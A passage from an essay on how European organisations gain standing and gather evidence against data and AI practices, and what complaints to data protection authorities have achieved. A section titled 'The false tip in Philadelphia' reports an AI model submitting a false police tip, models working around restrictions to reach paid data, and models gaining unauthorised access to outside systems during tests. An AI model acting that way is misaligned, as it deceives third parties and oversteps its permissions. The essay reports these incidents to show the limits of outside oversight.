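Requiring organisations to show support in advance also perversely favours companies accused of secrecy. The better a company hides a practice, the fewer people know there is anything to support, and the harder it is for an organisation to prove that it is fit to challenge the practice.

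### Older women and the climate

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights, has developed a way to judge an association mainly by its purpose and competence. Four women and KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of older women, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. In April 2024 the Court held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, and unanimously that it had denied access to a court (European Court of Human Rights, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, press release, 2024).

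The association won, but the Court rejected the four women's claims because none of them met its conditions for individuals. ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* explains that a person must show high-intensity exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection. Cornerstone Barristers' *Pioneering Verdict* quotes the different conditions for associations. An association must be lawfully established or have standing to act in the country, have the dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people there, and be "genuinely qualified and representative" to act for those whom climate change threatens.

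The European Court of Human Rights also considers whether an association is "representative", looking at its membership, activities, non-profit character and openness of governance. It does not require the members to make up a set proportion of the group. KlimaSeniorinnen had more than 2,000 members, a tiny fraction of Switzerland's older women.

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) summarises what governments and outside bodies told the court about who may bring climate cases. The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, argued that the cost and scientific difficulty of these cases make associations uniquely suited to bringing them. A network of national human rights institutions added that individuals may be unable to go to court themselves, and that protecting their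 long-term interests may depend on associations acting while the harm can still be prevented. Romania objected that the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring in the public interest. Slovakia warned against extending victim status to every potentially vulnerable group and against inferring a risk to a group from statistics.

The Court has since refused to apply its climate rules on standing to other dangers. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, decided in January 2025, residents and five local environmental associations complained about decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples, in an area with almost three million inhabitants (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). The Court heard residents' complaints but denied the associations standing. According to Francis Taylor Building's *Putting Out Fires*, it reasoned that climate change is a common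 concern of humankind and requires sharing burdens between generations, and that neither consideration applied to the dumping. Opinio Juris' *Not a Leg to Stand On* (2025) criticises the two judgments for making the rules on standing even more uncertain.

The criticism seems fair, at least for associations. Cost, scientific complexity and the difficulty of acting alone are also reasons to let associations act in pollution cases. The Court's reasons explain why climate change matters to everyone, but not why an association of people living beside a toxic dump is any less able to speak for its members.

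A competence test resembles what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls surrogate representation. *Rethinking Representation* (2003) describes members of the US Congress who feel responsible for people outside their own districts, such as Barney Frank, an openly gay congressman from Massachusetts who spoke for gay people across the country. Those outside his district had little power over him because they could not vote for or against him. Mansbridge therefore judges the legislature as a whole, rather than each surrogate's relationship with the people represented. She considers whether it includes the important perspectives and gives conflicting interests weight in proportion to the number of people who hold them.

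This suits people who do not know that they form a group, because it requires no relationship with the representative. But the gay Americans in her example knew they were a group and could write to Frank if they thought he had got something wrong, which people with a "bku" cookie cannot do. Courts also lack the other safeguard, a legislature whose members hold different views. Dutch law gives rival organisations three months to bring a similar claim, but they will all be suing the same company. The Court of Appeal noted that some of the ten million may like personalised advertising, but nobody in the case represents them. The Dutch researchers' proposal to let outsiders submit comments in collective damages cases would help.

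### People at risk from an accident

Suppose an AI company lets an advanced model operate much of its software with weak safeguards, and a malfunction could disable hospital and payment systems in several countries. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but everyone who depends on those systems is at risk, including people who have never heard of the company. A four-year-old Dutch non-profit with its own engineers, several published studies and 4,000 members wants a court to order better safeguards. Assume the company is breaking a rule that the court can enforce.

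An organisation acting for people at risk from a company's AI could probably become a qualified entity under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, provided that its statutes mention consumers and it has spent a year working for them. The people at risk would not need to know about it, and it could act before an accident because the Directive covers people who "may be harmed". The Directive's limit to consumers could be a problem, since a patient whose hospital uses the company's software is hard to describe as one. Approval also would not show a judge that the organisation understands AI safeguards. A shoppers' association with no engineers could get the same status and ask for safeguards that don't work.

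If the court demanded proof of support, the organisation could point to its 4,000 members, about 0.02% of the Dutch population of 18 million. It would need 135,000 to match the share represented by The Privacy Collective's clicks. One of The Privacy Collective's difficulties would disappear, because everyone in the country is at risk and supporters would only have to prove that they live there. A random survey could reach people who had never thought about the danger, and it might show broad support. But their answers would depend heavily on how the question described a small chance of a very large disaster, and a majority in favour of safeguards would not show which ones a judge should order. A Dutch survey would also leave out the people at risk in other countries.

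The organisation would do well on purpose and expertise, but it would have difficulty finding a court that would apply those criteria. In Strasbourg it would have to complain about the Dutch state's failure to regulate the company, and after *Cannavacciuolo* it would need to persuade the judges that AI accidents, like climate change, deserve an exception. It could argue that such an accident might cross borders and do irreversible damage, and that the evidence is too technical and expensive for one person to assemble.

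The evidence would be weaker than in the climate case. The judges in that case had an estimate that human-induced climate change caused 31.3% of heat-related deaths in Switzerland between 1991 and 2018, a scientific consensus, and the commitments states had made in the Paris Agreement. No comparable statistics exist for large accidents with AI models, which makes Slovakia's objection about inferring a risk to a group harder to answer.

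Without an exception, perhaps nobody can bring the case. The residents near Naples could rely on where they lived, and the older Swiss women had an association that the Court was willing to hear. A person at risk from the AI accident is no more exposed than her neighbours, so she would struggle to show high individual exposure, and her association would have no standing to act for her.

Even if the judges heard the organisation, people at risk might disagree with what it asked for. Its engineers might want the model switched off until the safeguards are ready, but some patients depend on treatment that the model schedules. A patients' association could tell the court how long those patients can safely wait.

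## How organisations find breaches that the affected cannot see

The non-profit in the hospital example already knew that the AI company's safeguards were weak. A real organisation has to find that out with no power to enter buildings or demand documents. Some evidence is public, and anyone with the right software can collect it. The company or agency under suspicion holds the rest, and the organisation has to get it from them, from an employee or through a court.

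### Scanning websites

Testing from outside works best when the whole breach is visible on a public page, as it was with the cookie banners that noyb complained about. According to noyb's *FAQs*, its scanning software saved each website's code, cookies and screenshots, along with a record of the data the site sent. A person then visited the site to check the result. Of the websites in the first wave, 81% had no "reject" button on the banner's first page and 90% gave users no easy way to withdraw consent (noyb, 2021).

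These percentages don't describe the web as a whole, since noyb chose sites partly because their violations were easy to detect. Each record is still good evidence against the site it came from.

noyb reckons that a company can change its banner settings in about 30 minutes, so a complainant has to record the evidence during the visit. The EDPB gave this as one reason why the complainant against VRT might have wanted noyb's technical help. noyb also scans sites repeatedly, in case a company submits false evidence or repairs its banner only after a procedure has begun.

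Regulators have similar tools. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, offers software that loads a list of pages in a browser with a new user profile. The software doesn't click on anything, so it misses whatever happens after a visitor logs in or presses "accept". noyb's scanner had trouble with unusual designs, so noyb had to review 36 large sites with custom-made banners by hand, including Amazon, Google and Facebook (noyb, 2021). Neither tool can follow the data after it reaches a company's servers.

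### Test accounts and trick questions

A scanner records what a website shows to one anonymous visitor, so a tester has to pose as different people to find out whether a system treats them differently.

Suppose an organisation suspects that an employer's screening tool marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. It sends 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. In 60 pairs only the applicant with the local name gets an interview, and in 30 pairs only the one with the foreign name does. If names made no difference, either applicant would be equally likely to be the one interviewed in those 90 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in a thousand experiments. With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be six to three, and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about half the time.

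The result would show that the employer's process disadvantages one group, but not whether the software or a recruiter was responsible. Fake applications also waste the employer's time and may breach its terms of use, and a fake benefit claim would be a crime. Test accounts are of little use where a system checks identities.

Chatbots are much easier to test, because anyone can question them repeatedly. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, and it produced a false story in which he had murdered two of his children. The story included the correct number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. That one answer was enough for noyb to file a complaint, because the GDPR requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate.

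One answer is weak evidence of how often this happens. Suppose a chatbot invents a crime in one out of 10,000 conversations. An organisation would need about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet 100 million real conversations would produce 10,000 false accusations. If 3,000 tests turn up nothing, the organisation can only be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. The company can search its logs of real conversations instead.

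### Asking for one's own data

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and to know where it came from and who receives it. An organisation can't use this right for itself, but it can help people to use it and study the replies. Each request starts with someone who suspects that a company holds data about them, and produces only that person's file.

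An access request revealed that TikTok had received data on a man's use of Grindr, a gay dating app, probably through a tracking company. A scan of TikTok's website would not have shown this. According to noyb, TikTok released the information only after repeated inquiries. AliExpress, an online marketplace, answered a similar request with a file that opened only once, and the messaging app WeChat did not answer one at all. People who receive an incomplete file usually cannot tell what is missing.

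noyb has also combined many people's files to examine a scoring system. CRIF, an Austrian credit agency, gives people scores that can stop them from getting a phone contract or a bank account, and for most people the score rests on little more than address, age and gender. In June 2025 noyb asked people in Austria to donate their CRIF data, and more than 2,400 did so. The files contained more than 28,000 scores that CRIF had passed to companies, and the first analysis found that men scored significantly worse than women and city dwellers worse than people in the countryside. noyb then began working with a professor of financial mathematics to compare the scores with the participants' actual finances.

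Like the people who join an organisation, the donors were not a random sample. Those who suspect they have a bad score have more reason to take part, but that alone wouldn't create a gap between men and women. Men with bad scores would also have to be more likely to volunteer than women with bad scores, which is possible but less obvious.

Even thousands of files don't show how a score is calculated, but the law gives people a right to some explanation. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, an Austrian customer had been refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of a credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the assessment company had to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, but did not have to hand over the algorithm. If a company invokes trade secrets, an authority or court has to see the information and weigh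 the company's interests against the person's. The right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and people can use it only if they know such a decision was made.

### Winning against a secret model

The Dutch organisations that challenged SyRI never saw its risk model. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a government system that linked tax, benefits, housing and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud. The law did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The government also kept the model and its risk indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt their behaviour.

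The claimants included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and several privacy groups. They challenged the published law that authorised the system. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that this law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. The state did not appeal.

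The state had to justify SyRI's interference with people's private lives, and keeping the model secret weakened its case because the judges could not check its account. The judges also could not establish whether SyRI discriminated, so the claimants ended the system without finding out whom it had wronged. The judges did note a risk of discrimination, because the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

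This approach needs a published law to challenge, and a company's ranking of job applicants is rarely based on one. The GDPR gives a weaker form of the same advantage by requiring companies to be able to demonstrate that they follow the rules. But an organisation still has to know that the company processes the data.

### The French benefits algorithm

Claimants in France have seen much more of the system they are challenging. CNAF, the national family benefits agency, calculates a risk score for each recipient and uses the scores to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions through freedom-of-information requests and published an analysis in 2023. The characteristics that raised a score included a low income, unemployment and an address in a poor neighbourhood. CNAF refused to release the version then in use.

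In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to abandon the scoring. They later obtained an internal study from 2025 and gave it to the court in December of that year. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the study recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

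On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of its new model, but the claimants are contesting a decision from September 2024, when CNAF was using a model from 2018. La Quadrature du Net pointed out that five days later CNAF was still arguing in court that the code should remain secret. The group requested the 2018 model on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed its next brief.

More organisations have joined the case, and the claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU Court of Justice. In early 2026 the written phase was about to close and the claimants expected a public hearing that spring, according to *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement by the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union among the claimants. No ruling seems to have been reported since.

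Even with the new code, outsiders can't easily reproduce a household's score. The minutes of CNAF's ethics committee describe a plan to run two models side by side from January 2026 to March 2027, with their weights changing over time. Anyone checking a score would need both models, the weights for the month of the score and the household's data, which is available only through an access request.

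The same minutes contain evidence that no outsider could have produced. Households that had reported a downward discrepancy of €150 in at least two quarterly income declarations were 2.9 times as likely to be targeted for checks. According to CNAF, a working group of the committee warned in November 2025 that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing households at random. Random checks would give the best evidence on bias, because they would show how often mistakes occur among households that the model does not flag.

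CNAF is a public body, so organisations can request its records under freedom-of-information law. A private company may keep equally revealing minutes about its own scoring system, but organisations can't use that law to request them.

### Researchers and insiders

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers access to data held by platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher proposes a project on a systemic risk, such as the effect of recommended videos on children's mental health. If a national regulator approves the project, the company must supply the data, which may include internal data, although it can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security.

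A campaigning organisation usually can't apply for a platform's non-public data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, because an approved researcher must belong to a research organisation and may use the data only to study systemic risks. It can read the results, which the researcher must publish free of charge. Non-profit bodies that meet the conditions have a right to collect public platform data, such as posts and view counts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 does not cover hiring tools or benefits systems.

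Insiders can reveal what a company never meant to share. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave US regulators and journalists thousands of pages of internal documents, including the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. noyb lists whistleblowers among the people who send it tips. An insider may supply a memo proving that a company knew about a problem, but an organisation can't plan a campaign around leaks, because they depend on someone choosing to risk their career. It also sees only the documents that person could access and chose to copy. The EU's AI Act adds a channel for insiders to report to the authorities.

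### When a judge can order disclosure

Article 18 of the Representative Actions Directive lets a qualified entity ask a court to order the defendant or a third party to disclose evidence. The entity must first present enough reasonably available evidence to support the lawsuit and indicate that the defendant or third party has more. States must provide penalties for disobeying such an order. The defendant can also request evidence from the entity.

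In the example of the pricing algorithm, 200 customers' receipts might be enough for a judge to order the company to produce records of all its prices. The organisation would then learn that the company had overcharged a million people, and by how much. Rules on confidentiality and proportionality may limit what the organisation receives, or who may read it.

Court-ordered disclosure can help an organisation with a little evidence get much more, but it is no use to one that has none. Courts also tend to order it late, after the parties have argued about whether the organisation may sue.

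### The false tip in Philadelphia

With advanced AI, the only evidence may be in the company's own logs. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, filled in a form on a website where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved murders. It falsely indicated that it might have information about one of the cases. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

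Nobody outside the company could have connected the tip to the AI model. The victim's family could not see the tip. The police could have found it in the site's records, but not discovered that an AI model had written it. A representative organisation could see neither the records nor the model's activity. The tip did little damage, but a more harmful action by the same model could have been just as hard for outsiders to trace.

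Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar behaviour into four categories, one of which is working around restrictions to reach paid data. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are reasonable grounds for leaving out details, but the omission means outsiders cannot check the company's assessment of the impact.

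A company can also miss incidents in its own records. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across its transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

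METR's involvement helped to uncover an incident before its investigators had read the transcripts. METR was involved because Anthropic had agreed to an investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. A representative organisation can't require a company to agree to such an investigation.

Voluntary disclosure also creates a dilemma for organisations. If they bring complaints mainly against companies that admit to problems, they give other companies a reason to keep quiet, but they can't simply ignore an admitted breach. A duty to report would ease this dilemma, because companies could no longer lawfully avoid complaints by saying nothing.

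### What outsiders can test

| Possible harm | What an outsider can do | What the company holds |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents facts about someone | Ask repeatedly and save the answers | Logs showing how often it happens |
| A scoring system disadvantages a group | Compare donated scores or send paired applications | The model and the data behind each score |
| An AI agent submits false information to a website | Ask the website's owner to check its records | The transcript that links the action to a model |
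| A model gains unauthorised access during internal tests | Very little, unless a victim notices | Transcripts and details of the test |
| Training gives a model a dangerous ability | Test the model once it is public | Training data and earlier test results |

An organisation with some money and technical skill can do much to investigate chatbots and scoring systems without anyone's permission. Most of its evidence will concern harm that has already happened, but for released products that is often enough to start a case.

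An organisation that tests a public model learns much less about what happened before its release. The models in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents ran without the safeguards built into the company's released models. They also had internet access by mistake, although they had been instructed that they were in a simulation. An outsider who repeated the tests on the public version of Claude would have been testing a different set-up, so a clean result would not have ruled out the incidents.

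Organisations can sometimes find a breach in the plans a company announces. In May 2025 Meta said that it would train AI on Europeans' personal data, and noyb sent it a letter demanding that it stop. If a plan itself breaks the law, an organisation can challenge it without inspecting the model, but this doesn't work when the danger is an ability that the company discovers only during training.

The non-profit in the hospital example would most likely depend on an insider or on the company's own disclosure. With only an engineer's account of missing safeguards, it would struggle to win a lawsuit, but it might persuade a regulator to use its powers to demand the company's documents.

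## What complaints to data protection authorities have achieved

An organisation whose evidence is too weak for a lawsuit can submit it to a data protection authority. The authority can demand documents, order a company to change a practice, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. By late October 2026, noyb counted 890 cases, mostly complaints to these authorities, and 408 of the cases were still pending.

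### From Vienna to Dublin

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an Austrian Facebook user, arguing that Facebook had forced its users to accept a new privacy policy. Facebook has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Austrian authority passed the complaint to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which became the lead authority. According to noyb's case records, the Irish staff wrote a draft report, a final report, a preliminary draft decision and a final draft decision.

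Other authorities received the Irish authority's draft decision in 2021, and several objected. The dispute was referred to the European Data Protection Board, which found in December 2022 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had no legal basis for using people's data for advertising. The following month the Irish authority fined Meta €395 million over the Facebook complaint and similar ones about Instagram and WhatsApp.

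That took more than four and a half years, and it didn't end the case. The EDPB had also held that the Irish authority should have investigated Facebook's use of sensitive data, such as data on health or sexual orientation. noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the Irish authority sued the EDPB over this and lost in January 2025. A year later, noyb's register still listed the complaint as pending.

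Some complaints stall because the authorities can't settle which of them should lead. noyb filed a complaint against Google in 2018, and the French authority fined the company €50 million in 2019. The rest of the complaint went to the Irish authority, which sent it back to France in January 2022 because it considered Google's American company responsible for the data. The French authority then planned to ask the European Data Protection Board which authority was competent. noyb also lodged a cookie complaint in Austria in August 2021. The Belgian Data Protection Authority (2025) records that this complaint reached the Dutch authority in January 2022, and that the Dutch accepted the lead and began investigating. It still ended up in Belgium, where the authority closed it without further action.

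A complaint can also stall within one country. In August 2021 noyb complained about two German news sites that made readers either accept tracking or pay for a subscription. Almost four years later neither of the responsible authorities had ruled, and the one in North Rhine-Westphalia had issued a decision explaining that it could not do so yet. The complainant sued both authorities. Such lawsuits can lead to a decision. The Swedish authority fined Spotify about €5 million in June 2023, after noyb had gone to court over the authority's inaction, but by then the complaint was more than four years old.

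### How many complaints end in a fine?

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) used the EDPB's statistics to calculate that, on average, 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%, and the Netherlands the lowest, at 0.03%. The authorities took a kinder view of the same period, and the EDPB (2023) called the first five and a half years of the GDPR a success.

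The 1.3% figure is weak evidence about complaints by organisations, because the statistics don't separate them from other cases. Those include complaints that individuals made without help and investigations that authorities opened themselves. Authorities also don't all define a complaint in the same way, and a fine is only one possible result. For example, if a shop answers a customer's request for her data because the authority wrote to it, she has got what she wanted, but the case is counted as one without a fine.

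noyb compares the 378 fines that the Spanish authority issued in 2022, against 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of Spain that year. The comparison is weak because nobody knows how many drivers were speeding. A camera also produces a ticket almost automatically, while most data protection cases need someone to read the file.

noyb's list of fines that followed its complaints had 13 entries in November 2026, equal to roughly 1.5% of its 890 cases, or 2.7% of those no longer pending. The true share is somewhat higher because one entry can cover several complaints, but it is still surprisingly close to the general average, given that noyb picks cases it expects to win. This is partly because noyb files many complaints in bulk, mainly to make companies stop a practice.

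noyb's counts of pending cases are also hard to interpret. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports almost 400. In 2025 noyb filed 21 complaints and more than 50 cases ended, which should have left about 370, yet it reported 460 pending at the end of the year. It may count appeals and lawsuits as separate cases. In early 2026, its register listed eight of its first 20 complaints as pending, although authorities had already issued a fine or an order in four of the eight.

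### 101 complaints about one practice

A better test is a set of complaints about the same practice, filed at the same time with many authorities. In July 2020 the EU Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield, an agreement under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States. The following month noyb filed 101 complaints against websites that were still sending visitors' data to Google or Meta in the United States. noyb's *101 complaints overview* shows the status of those complaints three years later.

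| Status in August 2023 | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Pending | 73 |
| Won | 9 |
| Partly won | 3 |
| Lost | 1 |
| Authority stopped investigating | 10 |
| noyb withdrew the complaint | 5 |

Authorities had decided 13 of the 101 complaints, and noyb had won 12 of the 13 at least in part. That is a success rate of 92% among decided complaints but only 12% among all 101. Depending on the outcome of the 73 still open, the overall rate could have ended up anywhere from 12% to 84%.

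The complaints all raised nearly the same legal question, so the large differences in speed must come mainly from the authorities. Sweden had closed all six of its complaints, while Ireland had closed none of its six and the Netherlands none of its five. According to noyb's *23 years of illegal data transfers* (2023), 20 of the 32 authorities involved had not decided any complaints. Austria was the first to decide one, after almost a year and a half. Only Sweden imposed fines, of €1 million on the telecoms company Tele2 and €25,000 on the online shop CDON.

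In most of the ten cases where an authority stopped investigating, the website had stopped using the Google or Meta tool. This was good for the sites' visitors, but it gave noyb no ruling to use against other websites. The complaints still had a wider legal effect, because the authorities set up a joint taskforce to deal with them. IAPP's *EDPB taskforce releases 'Schrems II' claims report* (2023) describes the taskforce's report as a common position on data transfers through Google Analytics and Facebook's business tools.

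noyb's register gives a later status for 35 of the 101 complaints. Combining noyb's entries for 20 of them in September 2025 with noyb's entries for another 15 a year later, it had won nine and lost two, five had ended in some other way and 19 were pending. One of the losses was the Belgian complaint about flair.be, which failed because of the mandate. The 35 include none of the six Irish complaints, so they can't stand in for the whole set, but more than half of them were undecided after five or six years.

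By then the EU had a new agreement on data transfers to the United States, which it approved in July 2023, so a decision on one of the old complaints would mostly concern past transfers.

### Two billion euros

The fines on noyb's list add up to about €2.04 billion. Most of them took between three and six years, as these examples show.

| Company | Complaint | Fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp) | May 2018 | January 2023 | €395 million |
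| Criteo, an advertising company | December 2018 | June 2023 | €40 million |
| Netflix | January 2019 | December 2024 | €4.75 million |
| Condé Nast, a magazine publisher | December 2019 | November 2025 | €750,000 |
| Xandr, an advertising company | 2020 | October 2026 | €8.5 million |
| Google, for adverts in Gmail | 2022 | September 2025 | €325 million |
| Fnac Darty, an electronics retailer | September 2023 | October 2026 | €7 million |

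noyb has claimed that almost 40% of all GDPR fines trace back to its work. This refers to the money, €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion that authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023. Two fines on Meta account for nearly all of it. Without them, noyb's share would fall to about 3.5%.

The larger of the two fines, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, is also the harder to attribute. The Irish authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative in 2020, but it did so after two Court of Justice rulings that Max Schrems, noyb's founder, had obtained. Those rulings followed his 2013 complaint about Facebook, made four years before noyb existed. Schrems's persistence probably caused the fine, but the case is not a typical example of what an organisation's complaint can achieve.

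A fine can also follow a complaint without resulting from it. In January 2025 noyb complained in Greece that TikTok was sending users' data to China, and that spring the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China. The Irish inquiry had begun in 2021, so noyb rightly leaves the fine off its list. PPC Land (2026) reports that authorities imposed €1.146 billion in fines in 2025, so this fine made up almost half of the total.

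None of this money reaches the people affected, because fines go to the state whose authority imposes them. Companies have not yet paid many of the fines on noyb's list because their appeals are pending. The fines' main benefit to users is deterrence, and noyb's evidence for that is a survey of data protection professionals. About 67% thought a fine on their own company would persuade its decision-makers to comply better, and about 62% thought even a fine on another organisation would influence their company. The survey collected opinions and did not measure what companies did, but its respondents work with those decision-makers.

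### Complaints about AI

The most ambitious AI complaints have challenged companies' use of personal data to train their models. What such a complaint achieved depends on whether the authority would have acted at the same time without it.

In June 2024 noyb complained to eleven authorities about Meta's plan to train AI on European users' posts. About a week later Meta suspended the plan at the Irish authority's request. noyb credits its complaints with prompting the suspension. They may well have added pressure, but Meta also paused in the United Kingdom, where noyb had not complained and the regulator had raised its own concerns. In May 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead, although no authority had yet decided whether the training was lawful. The dispute then moved to the courts.

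Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X, formerly Twitter, to court in early August 2024 over its use of posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed on 8 August to suspend the practice. Four days later, noyb filed nine complaints against X, too late to explain the suspension. The Commission's *Annual Report 2025* records that it opened an inquiry into X's training in April 2025. The complaints could have contributed to that, but the Commission was already pursuing X.

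noyb's two complaints against OpenAI are about false statements. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. The second was Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about the invented murders. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. Norway passed the complaint to Ireland, the lead authority for OpenAI, where it was still pending when noyb published its report for 2025.

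The fastest result came in Italy. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reached the top of the app charts on 27 January 2025. The next day Euroconsumers, a group of European consumer organisations, and its Italian member Altroconsumo complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Euroconsumers (2025) asked the Garante to urgently and temporarily restrict DeepSeek's use of Italians' data. The Garante sent the company questions the same day. DeepSeek answered that the GDPR did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

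The Garante probably would have acted against DeepSeek without the organisations' complaint, although its order came two days later. It had blocked ChatGPT in 2023 on its own initiative, and it published its concerns about DeepSeek on the day the organisations complained, so it must have been looking at the chatbot already. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), refers to the Garante's own questions and does not mention the complaint. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* mentions the complaint only as something the authority had received beforehand. The Garante may still have used the organisations' analysis of DeepSeek's privacy policy.

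The Garante could act quickly partly because DeepSeek had no office in the EU. This meant there was no lead authority, so the Garante could act alone, without sending drafts to other authorities. Its order therefore covered only Italy, and organisations belonging to Euroconsumers had to ask for the same action in Spain, Portugal and Belgium. For a company with a Dublin office, the procedure is slower but the result applies across the EU.

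Some less prominent AI complaints have had effects that are easier to trace. Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company, sells reports on people's reputations that mix data from social networks with AI-generated personality traits. After noyb complained in September 2025, the Lithuanian authority concluded that the problem might affect many people and opened its own investigation. It then discontinued the complaint because Lithuanian law does not let it examine a complaint that overlaps with an inspection. This looks like a failure in a count of complaints, although getting the authority to investigate is close to what a representative organisation should hope for.

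In August 2024 noyb complained about KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency whose automated score had led an energy company to reject a customer automatically. The Austrian authority ruled that this was unlawful and forbade KSV1870 to run automated credit checks with the customer's data unless he consents. He won completely, but the ban protects only him. Other people the agency has scored can use the ruling as a precedent if they find out that they were scored.

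Delay is especially harmful in AI cases because companies can finish training their models, and lawmakers can change the rules, before an authority reaches a decision. In October 2026 EU member states backed a change to the GDPR that noyb's *AI* (2026) says would create massive loopholes for AI companies. The Commission had proposed letting these companies rely on a "legitimate interest" when they train models on personal data, the legal basis that Meta claims and noyb disputes. If the change becomes law, an authority that eventually decides the 2024 complaints may be able to rule only on training that finished long before.

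### When an authority may do nothing

An authority that finds a breach does not have to punish it. In case C-768/21, an employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. She confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on, and the bank disciplined her and reported the breach to the authority in Hesse. The customer learned of it by chance and complained. When the authority took no action, he asked a court to make it fine the bank.

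The Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that an authority may choose not to use its powers if they are not needed to remedy the breach and ensure full enforcement of the GDPR. This could apply, according to the court's press release, *Personal data protection* (2024), where a company took the necessary measures as soon as it learned of the breach. Authorities must still ensure a high and consistent level of protection through strong enforcement, and national courts can check whether they did.

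This means an organisation can insist that an authority deal with its complaint but cannot insist on a fine. How much that matters depends on the type of breach. The savings bank had one disobedient employee and reacted at once. A company that tracks its users without consent has usually chosen to do so. Suppose it earns €1 million a year from the tracking and stops after four years, when the authority contacts it. If the authority then closes the case without a fine, the company keeps the €4 million and learns that it can safely continue such practices until someone complains. The judgment does not clearly cover a company that knew about its own practice all along, so an organisation could argue that strong enforcement requires a fine in such a case.

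### More complaints than authorities can handle

Authorities also leave complaints unresolved because they have too many. E+H's *Data Protection Supervision 2025* reports that individual complaints from within Austria rose from 2,389 in 2023 to 3,019 in 2024 and 5,300 in 2025. The Austrian authority completed 3,403 in 2025, so its backlog grew by about 1,900. If both numbers stayed the same for three years, the backlog would grow by another 20 months of work. In September 2025 the authority announced that it would restrict its activities because of budget cuts.

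In Germany, too, submissions to the Hamburg authority rose by 60% in 2025, according to MLex's *Hamburg data watchdog received 'exploding number of complaints,' 2025 report says*. Complaints and inquiries to the federal authority have more than doubled since 2023.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises only the EU's own institutions, but in 2025 it received 2,725 complaints about companies, national authorities and international organisations, up from 555 in 2024. According to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026), the EDPS linked the increase to automated and AI-based tools, and most of the complaints were inadmissible. Complaints sent to the wrong authority create work for it without helping the people who complain.

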